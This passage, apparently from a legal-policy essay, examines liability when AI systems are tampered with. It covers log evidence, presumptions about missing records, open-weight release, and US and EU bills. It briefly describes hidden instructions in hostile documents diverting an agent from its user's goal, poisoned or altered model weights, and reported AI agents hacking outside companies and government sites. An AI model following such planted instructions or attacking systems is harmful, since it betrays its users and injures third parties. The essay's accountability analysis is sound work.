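None of the three types is designed for cases involving an outside attacker. A court might find a hostile document in a complete log, but it could not tell from the log that someone had altered the weights. Suppose an attacker's hidden instruction made an agent abandon its user's goal, and the log did not record the instruction. The court would find no chain of steps leading from the goal to the harm, classify the case as drift and hold the developer strictly liable. The victim would get compensation, but the court would have blamed the developer's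 design for something an attacker did. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

### Linking liability to evidence

When logs are missing or unreliable, Yao would also let courts shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. Under a similar rule for weights, if B had no record of the file it received, a court would presume that the alteration happened while B held it. B could rebut this with other evidence.

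Such a presumption would weaken the incentive to avoid keeping records. It could also apply to defendants that the EU Product Liability Directive does not cover.

To be fair to the business, the presumption should cover only what the missing record would have shown. The business should be able to rebut it by proving that an intruder erased the record, although a court could ask why there was no copy elsewhere.

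Having the right records should not guarantee immunity either, because a correctly signed model can still be poisoned. Under S. 5051, a US Senate bill on AI agents, certification by a recognised body would create a presumption of compliance that the other side could rebut, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a more generous option, in which developers get immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. That would encourage A to look for poison and report it. But if the audit missed something, the patient would bear the loss, and A would have little reason to do more than the auditor required.

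Another bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If the incident was serious enough for the bill to cover, B would not be allowed to delete the file it received from A.

#### Effects on small firms and open release

Rules about evidence can favour large firms because many of the costs are the same whatever a firm's size. A yearly bill of 50,000 euros is 5 per cent of a 1 million euro turnover, but 0.005 per cent of a 1 billion euro turnover. The burden on small firms depends on which records the rules require. Free tools can hash and sign a model in minutes, so a presumption against unsigned weights would do little harm to small firms. Keeping all of a model's pre-training data, or secure logs of every medical conversation, costs much more.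 A presumption that covered those records could drive small firms out of the market or make them depend on a large company's hosting service.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can sign the files but has no logs of what others do with them. The presumption about logs should therefore apply to whoever ran the system.

Strict liability is a greater threat to open release. Under the Future of Life Institute's first bill, a developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version for five years. A can't recall those versions and may earn nothing from them. A could avoid most of this risk by offering the model only through its own servers, but the patient's expert would then lose the free access to the original weights needed to compare B's file with A's. The bill's high thresholds would exempt most open projects,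 including university projects, but not the largest models.

Exempting all open releases would go too far, because A would have less reason to screen its data. A lighter duty to publish signed hashes and a record of data sources would preserve open release and give B something to check.

### Bills before the US Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let people injured by AI systems sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer distributed it. The bill counts the choice of training data as part of design, which would help a patient who blamed A's screening.

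Several parts of the bill would affect tampering cases:

- A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but the definition covers only deliberate changes by a deployer. A stranger's edit to the weights would not normally count. The patient would still have to show that the system was defective when the developer distributed it.
- A court could infer a defect without identifying it, much as under the existing malfunction doctrine, provided that the harm was not solely due to other causes. A company could point to a later attack as such a cause.
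- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. C might have to pay for B's mistake and then try to recover the money from an insolvent company.
- If both are at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing, since joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole loss. If courts limited each party to its own portion, a business with a small share would again have little reason to pay for an expensive check.

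According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Act would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and government websites, Hawley called for a separate law on "rogue" agents. According to Roll Call, it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and criminal penalties for hacking would apply to both. The planned bill is called the AI Agent Accountability Act, and its other sponsor is Senator Chris Murphy (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but the next day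 LaCasse still described it as a plan.

Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, and B's failure to compare two hashes might not qualify. The bill also targets attacks by AI systems rather than attacks on them. However, if another company's agent broke into A's download page and changed the weights, that company could be liable for the attack. LaCasse reports that Ohm proposed going further at the hearing on 30 September. He suggested strict liability for serious injuries or deaths linked to AI-related cyber incidents, and a right for consumers to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an AI agent carries out an attack.

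On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The clinic's patient is a third party to A, so the act could make it easier for the patient to sue A.

Other federal proposals could help developers. The Fulcrum describes a framework that would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If "misuse" included tampering, A could escape liability even for an attack it should have prevented. In September, senators were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, which resembles the prior regulation that Ramakrishnan wants.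 But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. If the override covered California's AB 316, companies there could again argue that an AI system had caused the harm by itself.

### The European Parliament's split

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have covered fault-based claims, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The clinic's patient could have used these rules in a negligence claim against C.

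On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back such rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to revive the directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

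The comparison with a phone charger works for a defective assistant, and the new Product Liability Directive already treats software as a product. The comparison works less well for a sound assistant that someone sabotaged at C. Kokalari's answer also has a gap, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and run AI systems but gives an injured patient no general right to compensation. If C carelessly let in a hostile document, the patient's claim against C would still depend on the law of the clinic's country.
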